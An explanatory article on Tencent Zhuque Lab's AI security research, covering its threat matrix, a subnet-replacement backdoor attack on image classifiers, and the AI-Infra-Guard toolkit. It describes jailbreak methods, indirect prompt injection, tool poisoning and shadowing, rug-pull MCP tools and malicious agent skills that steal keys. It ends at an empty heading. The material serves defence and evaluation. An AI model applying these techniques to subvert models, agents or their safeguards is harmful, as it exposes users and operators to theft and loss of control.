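# Tencent Zhuque Lab and its research on the security of large language models

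## What is Tencent Zhuque Lab, and what did it do before language models?

Tencent Zhuque Lab (朱雀实验室) is a security research group at Tencent, the Chinese internet company that runs the messaging service WeChat. Its staff attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, and publish their findings and free tools, including the open-source testing platform AI-Infra-Guard. Zhuque is the Vermilion Bird of Chinese astronomy, and some machine-translated pages call the lab "Suzaku Lab", from the Japanese reading of the name.

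Tencent Zhuque Lab says it was founded in 2019 and is part of Tencent's Security Platform Department. It lists four research areas: large language model security, AI agent security, the use of AI in security work, and detection of AI-generated content. These areas describe its current work much better than its early work. The papers published under the lab's name between 2020 and 2023 were about image classifiers, while by late 2026 the lab was publishing mostly on agents and on flaws in the Linux kernel.

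The lab names few of its people. Jifeng Zhu and Yang Bai list it as their affiliation on research papers, and both have published with Yong Yang of the Security Platform Department. Yang is probably the department's head, since 勃潺 (2019), a reporter for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, names a Yang Yong in that post in *万物互联时代 网络攻击场景呈现多样化趋势*. A researcher known as nEINEI claims in a speaker biography to have led Tencent's AI threat matrix in 2020, after working at McAfee Labs. nEINEI is probably a member of Zhuque Lab, but this is unconfirmed because the biography gives the current employer only as "an internet company".

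Tencent has other security labs, and their work overlaps. Tencent Xuanwu Lab established itself by finding flaws in ordinary software such as Adobe Reader, WinRAR, Android privacy apps and the process launcher in macOS, and has also written about quantum computers and encryption. Keen Lab worked on connected cars. In 2019, as 勃潺 reported, its researchers set off a Tesla's automatic wipers without rain, steered the car with a wireless game controller, and made its Autopilot steer into the oncoming lane by sticking a marker on the road. Zhuque Lab was the one whose stated remit included AI, but this distinguishes it less now that Xuanwu also studies coding agents. Xuanwu says its own AI system solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks on CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities.

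### Terms from the lab's present work

*Red teaming* means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. Two kinds of attack on language models come up often. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. *Prompt injection* places instructions in a model's input that override those of its user or developer. It is indirect when the instructions are in outside content, such as a web page the model reads while doing a job. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect prompt injection.

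The risks are greater with an *agent*, a language model connected to tools, because it can act as well as answer. Many agents reach their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. AI applications use MCP to find and call external tools, which MCP servers supply. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Time for an AI Health Check?* (2025) likens MCP to a plugin for large models. It also counts more than 700 research papers on jailbreaks by July 2025.

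An *agent skill* is an installable package of written instructions, and often scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. Tencent Zhuque Lab calls skills the main way agents gain the ability to carry out operations for users, and links their spread to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in early 2026. Installing a skill means trusting a stranger's instructions, and a January 2026 summary in the lab's *All Articles* describes how an attacker could use a seemingly harmless GIF maker or calculator to steal secret keys or deploy ransomware.

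### The AI threat matrix

The lab's first large public work was *AISecMatrix* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2020), a catalogue of the known ways to attack a machine-learning system, written from the attacker's point of view. Zhuque Lab now lists the matrix as one of its own products, but it made the matrix jointly with Tencent AI Lab, the company's general AI research group. The credits name six people from each lab, with those from Tencent AI Lab listed first.

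The entries follow the life of an AI system. The first ones cover the environment where developers build a model: software libraries with known bugs, badly configured servers, tampered chips, and malicious files passed off as ready-made models. Then come attacks on the training data, the training process, the deployed model file, and the model in use. Another group covers the theft of a model's architecture, and the last entries describe the resulting wrong predictions and leaked information. Most entries include advice on defence, but Wu and colleagues admit that no mature defence exists for several of them.

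Some of the cases involve no machine learning. In June 2020 Microsoft warned that attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners on clusters running Kubeflow, a system for managing machine-learning jobs, because users had exposed its control panel to the internet. Other cases could only happen to a neural network. For example, researchers outside Tencent cut an image classifier's accuracy from 70% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of the model's 93 million bits. BestHub's *What’s Inside Tencent’s AI Security Attack Matrix?*, a summary of Tencent's launch article, adds that the team graded each technique's maturity as well established, still in research, or potential. The team reviewed thousands of papers and real incidents over six months.

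The matrix takes its format, with acknowledgement, from ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains for conventional computer networks. MITRE soon had an AI matrix of its own, which bears on the lab's claim to have produced "the world's first systematic AI security threat framework". Adversa AI's *Towards trusted AI Week 43* cites press coverage from 22 October 2020 of this Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the work of 13 organisations. Vumetric's *A new threat matrix outlines attacks against machine learning systems* (2020) connects it with Microsoft and MITRE.

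Tencent's text may well have come first, but by less than five months if so, and it filled in a template that MITRE had designed. The text mentions the June 2020 mining attacks, so Tencent finished it after that, and nEINEI's biography dates its completion to 2020, but neither source gives an exact date. "One of the first two" would be a safer description than "the world's first".

### Adversarial examples

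An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For an image classifier, the attacker looks for a change that people won't notice but that makes the model assign the image to another class. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the change directly, but one who can only send queries has to search for it. Wu and colleagues estimated that attacking a face-comparison system this way takes thousands of queries, enough for the operator to notice and block the attack. They thought the danger would become serious if someone got that number below a hundred.

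Attacks on physical objects are harder because printers distort colours, and camera angles and lighting vary. Researchers usually simulate these variations while designing the pattern so that it still works after printing. In the standard demonstration, black and white stickers on a stop sign caused a classifier to label it as a speed limit sign.

Researchers outside Tencent produced that experiment and the other worked cases in this part of the matrix. The closest example within Tencent is Keen Lab's work with a marker on the road. Zhuque Lab contributed a survey of adversarial examples, and its own attack research is on backdoors.

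### A backdoor that needs no access to training

A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model. The model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, such as a small coloured patch in the corner of a photograph, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the patch to some training images, relabel those images as "bird", and let the victim train on the result. This requires some control over the data or the training. Wu and colleagues recognised this limitation and wrote in the matrix that it would be "very valuable to study the backdoors injection from outside invaders".

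Jifeng Zhu, one of the matrix's contributors, helped to do that the next year. *Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) described an attack on models already in service. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture, which is often a standard public design, but not its weights.

The attack begins away from the victim's machine. The attacker trains a very thin network with the same layers as the target but, for most of its depth, only one channel wide where the original has dozens or hundreds. This thin network $s$ has a single output and a single job, which is to stay at zero on ordinary images and jump to a large value when the trigger is present:

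$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[(s(x;\theta)-0)^2+\alpha\,(s(t(x);\theta)-100)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $t(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to detecting the trigger relative to staying inactive without it. The attacker then overwrites an equally thin slice of the victim's model with this network, sets the connections between the slice and the rest of the model to zero, and connects the slice's output to the target class. The slice contributes nothing on a clean image, but when the trigger appears, its output pushes the target class's score far above the others. Large networks have spare capacity, so losing one slice, under 0.05% of the model in the main example, barely affects normal performance.

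In tests on ten separately trained copies of VGG-16, a common image classifier, the share of triggered images that landed in the attacker's class rose from 0.77% to 96.01%. Average accuracy on clean images fell by 0.31%. A longer paper on the same attack, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, covered more models, on a small set of images (CIFAR-10) and a much larger one (ImageNet). These are the median results of ten attempts each:

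| Model | Images | Attack success | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 100.00% | 0.24 |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 100.00% | 5.68 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 99.91% | 13.56 |

The attack nearly always works, but it is easier to notice in some models than in others. MobileNet-V2, a compact model designed for phones, loses 9 to 14 points of accuracy, which a user might notice. This weakens the researchers' argument, because they worry mainly about ordinary users' devices, where compact models tend to run. They acknowledge the weakness on small models. In their introduction, however, they cite more favorable figures than their results support overall. They give a loss of 0.02% for VGG-16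 on CIFAR-10, which is a twelfth of the median in the table, and a loss under 1% on ImageNet, which holds only on the looser measure that counts a prediction as correct if the right answer is among the model's top five.

The team also carried out the attack on running systems in their laboratory. They intercepted the operating system's file-loading functions on Windows and Linux, so that the weights changed as they loaded into memory while the file on disk stayed intact. Printed triggers also worked on a T-shirt, at various distances from the camera, and through a beer glass. Inspecting the model before release cannot detect a change made later. When Qi and colleagues applied several standard backdoor defences to the altered model, many failed. One called STRIP could be effective against simple patches, though it reduced speed and accuracy somewhat.

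An attacker who can rewrite a program's memory can already do a great deal of harm, but the researchers argue that a backdoor adds stealth and scale. Antivirus software does little to check model files, and because the overwriting needs no calculation on the victim's machine, one fixed piece of malware could infect every copy of a popular architecture. This is plausible, but the researchers demonstrated it only in their own laboratory.

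### Backdoors put to use, and a defence

Yang Bai's papers explore other aspects of backdoors. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) uses a backdoor to protect copyright. Suppose someone releases a set of images for academic use only and suspects a company of training a product on it. If the owner planted a backdoor in the images before release, any model trained on them will react to the trigger, and the owner can check for this reaction just by querying the product.

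In earlier versions of this idea, the trigger always led to the same wrong answer, so anyone who discovered it could steer the model's predictions. Bai and her co-authors instead gave the marked images random labels. A model trained on them still makes mistakes when the trigger is present, but the wrong answers are unpredictable. They measure this unpredictability by the entropy of the model's predictions, which is highest when the wrong answers spread evenly over all the classes. To test a suspect model, the owner compares the probability it gives to the right label with and without the trigger, over many images, and runs a paired t-test to see whether the drop exceeds a set margin.

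Anyone who looks at a marked image can easily spot a random label, so another version keeps the labels correct and alters only the pictures. It is stealthier but less effective. Li and colleagues call the scheme "harmless", which is a slight overstatement, because someone who finds the trigger can still make the model err, though they can no longer choose the error.

In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a defense that divides suspect training data into a clean pool and a polluted pool, adjusts the division during training, and handles the two pools differently so that the model does not learn to respond to the trigger. They report success against six leading backdoor attacks.

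University researchers were central to all of this work. The first authors came from Zhejiang and Tsinghua universities, and Bai shared equal credit on the watermark paper. The lab was more a partner in a productive academic field than the leader of its own research programme.

### Conference record and book

The lab says that its research has appeared at two security conferences, Black Hat and DEF CON, and four academic ones, ICLR, CVPR, NeurIPS and ACL. The papers above appeared at three of the academic conferences. The longer subnet paper was at CVPR in 2022, the splitting defence at CVPR in 2023 and the watermark at NeurIPS in 2022. The short subnet paper was at a 2021 ICLR workshop, which is less selective than the main programme. The lab also says that Black Hat's organisers selected AI-Infra-Guard for Arsenal, where developers demonstrate tools.

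The lab is the only source for its claimed appearances at ACL and DEF CON. nEINEI's biography lists ACL, along with talks at Black Hat, CanSecWest and the Chinese conference XCon, but it covers work for more than one employer and does not link any of the talks to Zhuque Lab. The lab has also written a book, *AI Security: Technology and Practice*.

### The AI-content detector

The Zhuque AI Detection Assistant is the lab's free product for the general public. It estimates whether AI made the material a user submits. The lab's website mentions text and images, and its profile on Product Hunt, a site where developers announce new software, adds video and support for several languages. The intended users include journalists, security staff and teachers.

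The lab has disclosed little about how the tool detects AI-generated content. It describes the method only as deep learning, for text and images alike, and says that the tool identifies such content "accurately", but gives no accuracy figures in either description. Assessing that claim would require the tool's *recall* (the share of AI-made items it catches) and its *false-positive rate* (the share of human work it wrongly flags). Independent tests that name the tool are hard to find, so it is unclear how often it flags human writing as AI-generated.

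For teachers, that question matters most. If a hypothetical detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate checked 200 essays, 20 of them written by AI, it would catch 18 of the 20. It would also flag 9 of the 180 human-written essays, so a third of the flagged essays would be false positives.

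## How does AI-Infra-Guard test an AI system?

AI-Infra-Guard is a free program that an organisation installs on its own network to test its AI systems. It checks the software that runs them for known flaws, audits the tools and skills that agents use, attacks finished agents through conversation, and tries to jailbreak the models underneath. It probably first appeared in early 2025. Tencent Zhuque Lab counted just over 1,600 stars (user bookmarks) for it on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2025, and SourcePulse's *AI-Infra-Guard by Tencent* lists the project as eight months old with 1,731 stars.

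At that time the program covered infrastructure, MCP servers and jailbreaks. Version 4.0 added the agent tester and a scan for OpenClaw installations in March 2026, according to the release log on the project's front page (Tencent, *A.I.G*). *Securing the AI Agent*, the lab's technical report (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives the fullest account of how the program works. Its list of contributors confirms that Yong Yang heads Tencent's Security Platform Department and lists Xing Zheng as head of the lab.

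### Four layers and four kinds of evidence

Yang and colleagues divide an AI system into four layers and argue that proving a flaw requires a different kind of evidence in each layer.

| Layer | Example of a flaw | Evidence | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A model server that strangers can use without a password | Signature: a known pattern, visible from outside | Fixed rules |
| Tools | An MCP server that runs a stranger's text as a command | Semantic: what the code or description means | A language model audits the code |
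| Agent behaviour | An agent that reveals its confidential instructions | Behavioural: what the agent does when provoked | A language model talks to the agent |
| Model | A model that answers disguised requests for weapon instructions | Statistical: how often attacks succeed | Many attacks, scored by another model |

They then recommend the method that uses the fewest resources while still producing the evidence each layer needs. For example, a fixed rule can recognise an outdated server faster than a language model, which might also give different answers on different runs.

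The argument against relying on a single method is sound. No text pattern can determine whether a jailbreak has worked on a model, and source code alone doesn't show how a deployed agent will respond to a stranger. Matching each layer to one method is less convincing. Agents are built on language models, whose answers vary, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the twentieth try. Testing an agent therefore requires statistics as much as testing a model does. The program doesn't keep to the matching either. Its MCP auditor can call live tools and assess their replies, which is behavioural evidence, and its infrastructure scan includes a model that looks at rendered web pages. Yang and colleagues present the scheme as a step towards a theory, but their equations only assign each layer its label, so it works better as a sensible rule for organising a toolkit.

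### Infrastructure scanning

The infrastructure scanner looks for software with a known vulnerability, usually one that has an entry (a CVE) in the public catalogue of such vulnerabilities. Suppose a company runs Dify, a platform for building agents, on an internal server. The scanner requests the front page and some other addresses on the server, and compares the replies with 107 *fingerprint* rules that identify software. The Dify rule matches if the page title is "Dify", or if a number computed from the site's icon equals a known value.

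The scanner only then sends another request to find the version. If the server returns "v0.7.2", the scanner strips the "v" and compares 0.7.2 with its vulnerability rules for Dify. A rule for versions below 0.8.0 would match, and the user would see the flaw, its severity and advice on fixing it. In June 2026 the scanner had 1,443 vulnerability rules for 75 components.

AI projects number their versions in irregular ways, so the scanner converts them before comparing:

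| Version reported | Version used in the comparison |
|---|---|
| v1.2.3 | 1.2.3 |
| b7824 (a numbered build) | 7824 |
| 2.3.dev (a development copy) | 2.3.0 |
| 1.0.0rc1 (a release candidate) | 1.0.0 |
| latest | higher than any real version |
| nothing left after conversion | 0 |

Some of these conversions can hide a flaw. A release candidate comes before the finished release, but the scanner treats the two as equal. If the developers fixed a flaw between the candidate and the finished 1.0.0, a rule for versions below 1.0.0 would miss the vulnerable candidate. Every rule aimed at older versions would also miss a year-old copy labelled "latest".

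Yang and colleagues sort the results by strength of evidence. *Verified* findings are the strongest, because the scanner has retrieved the exposed material. For example, it requests addresses where agents keep their settings and checks that the reply is a valid settings file or contains what looks like a real password or key. *Version-based* findings rest on a version number in an affected range, as in the Dify example. *Inferred* findings come from 87 rules with no version condition, which match whenever the scanner recognises the component. Some of these flaws affect every version, and others have no public demonstration yet. One is a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers did not know about when it was found.

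The scanner may also recognise a component but fail to read its version. Yang and colleagues describe this case inconsistently. They first say that matching a rule with a version condition requires a known version, but shortly afterwards say that the scanner reports such a rule even when the version is missing, to avoid missing a relevant flaw.

If the second account is right, one unreadable version number could make the scanner report a very long list of vulnerabilities. NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.15* (2026), a copy of the project's change log, gives 655 known vulnerabilities for OpenClaw alone. The second account would also undercut the developers' claim, reported in Zorz's *AI-Infra-Guard* (2026), an article for the news site Help Net Security, that false positives in this module depend purely on how accurately the scanner identifies software. A scanner that doesn't know the version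 can identify a server correctly and still report flaws that an update has already fixed.

### Auditing tools and skills

An MCP server is ordinary software with an added risk, because the agent's model reads each tool's description and tends to trust it. An attacker can hide instructions in the description, a technique usually called *tool poisoning*. AI-Infra-Guard uses a language model to recognise misleading descriptions and to follow text through a program to the point where it becomes a command, because fixed rules can't do either reliably.

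If the user supplies source code, the model audits it in three stages. It works out what the project does, looks for possible flaws, and then re-checks them to remove false positives. In each stage, it repeatedly opens a file or runs a search, then decides what to do next. When the record of this work grows too long for the model, the program replaces the older parts with a summary.

The model follows ten written rules, which Yang and colleagues call *Prompt-as-Rule*. Each rule defines a flaw, describes code that suggests it, and lists exclusions, which are cases the model must not report. For command injection, the model has to trace text from the network to a function that runs commands. It discards or downgrades flaws that only someone already using the machine could exploit. The exclusions take up much of each rule because, in the developers' experience, the main weakness of a model auditor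 is reporting too much. They may also make the model miss some real flaws, especially on MCP servers that run on a user's own computer, where an attacker's text can arrive through a misled agent.

If the user supplies only the address of a live server, the auditor can't see the code. It lists the server's tools, reads their descriptions, calls them with test inputs and judges the replies. A reply containing a database's contents proves a vulnerability, but an attempted attack alone doesn't, since the auditor wrote it. The paper uses the term "tool poisoning" in two ways. In the main text it means a malicious description, but in the appendix it means tampering with the values a tool returns, and hidden instructions in descriptions are called "tool shadowing".

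The auditor is open to indirect prompt injection, because a malicious project can contain a comment telling it to ignore a flaw or declare the scan finished. AI-Infra-Guard separates the material being audited from the auditor's instructions and tells the model to treat that material only as data. The file-reading tool also blocks access to anything outside the project. Yang and colleagues describe that restriction only for the file reader, although the MCP auditor can also run shell commands.

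The developers write that outside content "cannot, by construction, add tasks or trigger completion". That can be true of the program around the model, but the content can still mislead the model into leaving out a finding, so a clean result on a suspicious server is weak evidence that the server is safe. The developers were more cautious with Zorz, calling the defence "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee".

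Skill scanning works in a similar way. The auditor compares a skill's stated purpose with what its instructions and scripts would do, without running the skill, and labels it normal, suspicious or malicious. For instance, reading a file of passwords may be legitimate for a settings manager but is suspicious in an unrelated tool. The program also checks download addresses and files against Tencent Cloud's records of known threats.

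OSV's *CVE-2026-84809* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that this scanner skipped all compiled Python files. An attacker could therefore put a malicious one beside harmless source code and still get a safe verdict. The entry rates the flaw as high severity and lists version 4.6.0, from late August 2026, as affected. It contradicts Yang and colleagues, who include compiled Python code among the disguises that the scanner can detect.

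### Attacking an agent through conversation

AI-Infra-Guard tests a deployed agent by using another agent to attack it. The attacking agent talks to the target as an ordinary user would, and can connect to agents built on platforms such as Dify and Coze or on other systems. Every message costs money and may count towards a usage limit, so AI-Infra-Guard is designed to avoid wasted attempts.

The attacker starts by asking what the target can do. Four workers then test for leaked data, misuse of tools, indirect prompt injection, and unauthorized access. If the target lacks the relevant ability, a worker sends at most one light probe and stops. Otherwise, it begins with a direct request and escalates only after a refusal, first to disguised requests and then to open jailbreaks. Once it confirms one case of a flaw, it stops looking for that flaw. Cankurt (2026), in a review of the tool titled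 *AI-Infra-Guard*, reports that a July 2026 update brought the number of attack types to ten, with five on by default.

Where possible, the tester plants a marker that makes it easy to check whether an attack succeeded. To test whether an agent can be made to open an address it shouldn't, the tester sends it to a page containing a secret code. If the code appears in the reply, the agent opened the page. To test for indirect injection, the tester hides an instruction in a document telling the agent to produce a certain phrase, then looks for that phrase in the answer. Yang and colleagues admit that unauthorised access is harder to judge, because the tester needs to know what the user has permission to see.

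Two of these tests are weaker than they look. The injection test puts its "document" inside the user's own message, whereas in a real attack it would come from a web page or file that the agent opened. A model may treat those sources differently, so an agent that passes the test could still fail against a real attack. In the other test, the developers count the disclosure of confidential instructions as objective evidence. But models can invent convincing instructions, so the agent's operator would have to check them against the original, which an outside tester doesn't have.

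The stop rule saves money but also limits what the results mean, because one success doesn't show whether the attack works every time or once in fifty attempts.

### Jailbreak evaluation

Tencent Zhuque Lab gives two reasons why jailbreaks keep working on models. The first is that *guardrails*, the separate filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, are usually much smaller models, which developers choose to save time and money. The lab compares this to a primary school pupil supervising a doctoral student. An attacker can write a request in a code or an obscure programming language that the large model understands but the small one doesn't.

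The second reason is that safety training may suppress harmful abilities without removing them. *Language Models Resist Alignment*, a prize-winning 2025 conference paper that the lab cites, found that larger and more thoroughly trained models return more readily to their earlier behaviour. The paper studied the effects of further training, so it supports the lab's claim about prompts only indirectly. The lab's explanation of guardrails is more directly relevant to that claim, but the lab supports it with an analogy and no measurements.

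The jailbreak test uses three models. A *simulator* writes or rewrites the attacks, the *target* answers them, and a *judge* decides whether each answer is a jailbreak. The user chooses a type of harm, an attack and a way of judging success. The test module extends DeepTeam, an open-source tool, and most of its attacks come from published research.

Some attacks are text transformations that need no model, such as ciphers, unusual scripts and invisible characters. Others have the simulator recast a request as a role play or lead up to it over several turns. After a refusal, one method returns to an earlier point in the conversation and tries a different approach. Another explores a branching tree of prompts. *Best-of-n* makes many small random changes to one request and succeeds if any version gets past the target's defenses.

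The main result is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues present it as comparable between models, but it is comparable only if the settings stay the same. With best-of-n, for example, if each version has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ versions succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The measured success rate also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge mistook 5% of refusals for jailbreaks, attacks on a model that refused everything would still appear to succeed 5% of the time. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the judge agrees with human reviewers.

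The choice of prompts can also change the result. The 16 datasets contain about 7,248 prompts, of which 3,030 (42%) come from a Chinese set, cnsafe, and 2,300 from SafeBench. A pooled score would mostly reflect those two sets, and the 116 prompts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would hardly affect it. For a particular harm, a separate score is more useful than the pooled one.

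### Large counts and few test results

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule counts describe scope, not effectiveness. The main gap in their report is that they don't measure what share of real flaws the infrastructure scanner, the MCP auditor or the agent tester finds, or how many false alarms each produces. A basic test would run each module on a mix of sound systems and systems with known flaws, and count the errors.

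Only skill scanning has such scores, which come from the lab's own benchmark, SkillTrustBench. The scanner wrongly flags between 1.20% and 18.67% of harmless skills, depending on the model. With the model that had the highest rate, about one flag in thirteen on the benchmark was wrong. Zorz mistakes the 18.67% for the share of flags that are wrong, and so concludes that nearly one flag in five is wasted effort. The share of wrong flags could be much higher in a marketplace where most skills are harmless.

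It is also unclear how much the scanner covers, because the published counts differ. In June 2026 the technical report gave 1,443 rules for 75 components, while Tencent advertised more than 1,600 CVEs and over 100 components on the project page. The two sets of figures may measure different things, since 107 fingerprint rules would fit the figure of over 100 components. The 655 OpenClaw entries made up about two fifths of the advertised CVEs.

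Some of the rules added nothing to what the tool could detect. NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.8* (2026) records that the developers deleted 143 duplicate files in May. In July they removed four rules with no matching fingerprint and corrected component names that didn't match, according to NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.5.0* (2026). This maintenance is useful, but it shows that a rule can count toward the total without ever detecting anything. The advertised total has kept rising and passed 2,000 in August, according to NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.6.0* (2026).

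### No login

The open-source version has no login, and Tencent warns users not to put it on a public network. The developers told Zorz that they designed it for a single operator, and they recommend placing a password-protected server in front of it. An unprotected copy is a risk because the program stores the access keys for the models it tests, and anyone who can reach it can use it to look for an organisation's weak points.

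An early flaw made this worse. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5585* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a way to extract information remotely from version 4.0 through its task details, and says the vendor did not respond to the person who reported it. However, NewReleases' *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.1* (2026) lists a change, dated 25 March, that hides access tokens in the task details. That was eleven days before the notice, so the developers had apparently already fixed the leak.

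### Rival tools and reception

Yang and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, AI-Infra-Guard is the only open-source framework that covers all four layers, and the only one that also audits skills. The claim about skills is wrong, because Agent Scan, a tool from the security company Snyk, checks agents, MCP servers and skills for hidden instructions and malicious code. Yang and colleagues list it in their comparison as Invariant MCP-Scan and mark it as unable to audit skills, but the title of the page they cite for it includes "agent skills".

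The broader claim is better supported. Agent Scan inspects what is on a user's machine and doesn't run jailbreak benchmarks against models. PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming tool, attacks models and agents but, according to Yang and colleagues' comparison, doesn't scan infrastructure or audit MCP servers. Breadth is convenient for a small security team, but it doesn't show that any module is better than a specialised rival. The tools also handle sensitive material differently. Agent Scan sends skills and tool descriptions to Snyk for analysis and starts local MCP servers to inspect them, while AI-Infra-Guard runs on the user's own network with a model of the user's choice.

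On 23 November 2026 Trendshift's *Tencent/AI-Infra-Guard* showed about 7,600 stars, 828 forks (copies made by other developers) and 30 contributors. PyRIT had about 5,000 stars. Stars measure interest more than use, and Tencent asks for them on the project page. Tencent thanks users at organisations including the bank ICBC, Lenovo and China Telecom, but does not say how widely any of them uses the tool. It lists 19 research papers that cite AI-Infra-Guard, at least one of them by the lab's academic partners.

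The lab gave its Arsenal demonstration at Black Hat Europe in London in December 2025. Black Hat (2025) announced 55 in-person demonstrations there, so selection is a modest distinction. The project page also displays a DeepSeek badge, which links to the Chinese AI company's directory of software that works with its models, under headings such as "Security" and "Office Addin". The listing shows that AI-Infra-Guard can connect to DeepSeek's models, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek tested how well the tool finds flaws.

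## What has the lab found about attacks on AI agents?

Between September 2025 and August 2026, Tencent Zhuque Lab used AI-Infra-Guard to study other people's software. The lab scanned MCP servers and agent skills, built a benchmark for skill scanners, and attacked an agent framework made by DeepSeek. Most of the results come from the lab alone. Outside researchers have since examined a skill marketplace that the lab studied and tested AI-Infra-Guard, reporting worse results for the scanner than the lab did.

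### MCP servers

In its earliest study, the lab scanned "thousands" of MCP projects, some from public directories and some from Tencent's own business. The lab's *Top 10 MCP vulnerabilities of 2025* reports that the scan found more than 4,000 new risks and coding flaws, and describes the ten most common types. Six are familiar from ordinary web software: command injection, remote code execution, database queries that an attacker can rewrite, keys written into the code, access to files outside the intended folder, and missing authentication.

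The other four depend on a model reading text that an attacker controls. Two are indirect prompt injection and tool poisoning. In tool poisoning, a tool's description might contain an instruction to read the user's login keys. *Tool shadowing* uses one tool's description to change how the agent uses another, such as a legitimate email tool. This can work even if the agent never calls the attacker's tool, because the model has already read the description. A *rug pull* is a tool that changes after the user has approved it. In the lab's example, a weather tool works normally three times and then starts reading the computer's configuration and sending it out.

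Any scan offers only limited protection against rug pulls. An auditor with the source code might notice the counter in the weather tool, but the operator of a remote server can replace the code the day after a clean scan.

The lab gives no count for any of the ten types, so readers can't tell how much more common one is than another. It also doesn't report how many of the 4,000 findings a person confirmed. Some of the examples are vulnerabilities only in a loose sense. The server mcp-terminal is meant to run commands, and mcp-python-interpreter is meant to run Python. They become dangerous when the operator leaves out a password or a sandbox, or when injected text reaches the agent that controls them. The study suggests that risky MCP servers were easy to find in 2025, but it can't show what share of servers were risky.

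### Skills on ClawHub

ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, opened in January 2026 with fewer than 2,000 skills. It had about 50,000 by April, when the lab scanned it. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* counts 15,427 developers, and the 20 most prolific had published 5,422 skills. One account published 955 in three months, and three accounts with nearly identical names had 551 between them.

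The lab infers that some publishers generate skills in bulk from templates, which is plausible. Two months later, the lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* used the same counts as evidence that malicious skills were being mass-produced, but the counts don't show that these publishers' skills were malicious.

The percentages don't fit the headline figure either. The lab says 27,818 skills, or 74.6%, declared a need for network access, which implies a base of about 37,300 skills, not 50,000. The top 20 publishers' 12.9% share implies another base, of about 42,000. Perhaps the lab could read permissions or publishers for only some of the skills, but it doesn't explain the difference. If the base were 50,000, the share with network access would be 56%, and the claim that three in four skills connect to the internet would be wrong.

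The lab found a skill that had passed ClawHub's own checks. ClawHub was already searching code for dangerous patterns, looking for signs of prompt injection, having a language model assess each skill, and scanning for known malware with VirusTotal. The skill supposedly recovered the state of distributed computer systems. Its Python script contained no openly malicious command, but it fetched data from a remote server, decoded the data in whatever order the server specified, and loaded the result in a way that let hidden code run. Each step can be innocent on its own, but AI-Infra-Guard rated the skill high-risk because the three together would give the server's owner control of the user's computer.

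The server no longer responded, so the lab built a stand-in to demonstrate the attack. The demonstration shows what the skill could do, but not that it ever harmed anyone. The script was called poc.py, and "PoC" usually stands for "proof of concept", so its author may have been a researcher testing ClawHub's defences.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has better evidence that live attacks were getting past ClawHub's defenses. Between February and May 2026 it found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two installed programs that steal data from Macs. Another hid its payload in a file with 22 MB of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to read. The last two exploited agents for money, one by steering users to affiliate links and the other by pooling the agents' cryptocurrency in a token scheme. OpenClaw deleted all five after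 Unit 42 reported them.

### ClawHavoc and the number of malicious skills

ClawHub had introduced its checks after ClawHavoc, a campaign in early 2026 that flooded the marketplace with imitations of popular tools. Tencent reports 1,184 malicious skills, 12 compromised publisher accounts, 247,693 installations and the theft of $2.3 million in cryptocurrency. The skills used written instructions to steal login keys and a script to install Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs.

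Unit 42 notes that Koi Security's original disclosure documented 341 skills. The lab's total may cover a longer period, because it would have made up more than half of the marketplace in January, when there were fewer than 2,000 skills. The security company Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks. The installation figure may also be unreliable, because anyone could inflate a skill's download count on ClawHub without logging in, according to findings by another company, Silverfort, that the lab itself describes.

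Later surveys of larger collections found far lower shares of malicious skills. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, cite a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. When they reviewed the 157 themselves, they judged only 95 malicious and 34 benign, with the rest in between. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) cites a count of 620 malicious skills among 150,108 from seven registries, or 0.41%.

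Careless code is much more common than malicious code. Snyk, which Tencent Zhuque Lab quotes, found at least one security issue in 36.82% of the skills it examined. The lab's statistics on permissions and web addresses describe what skills can do, but don't distinguish careless developers from criminals.

### SkillTrustBench

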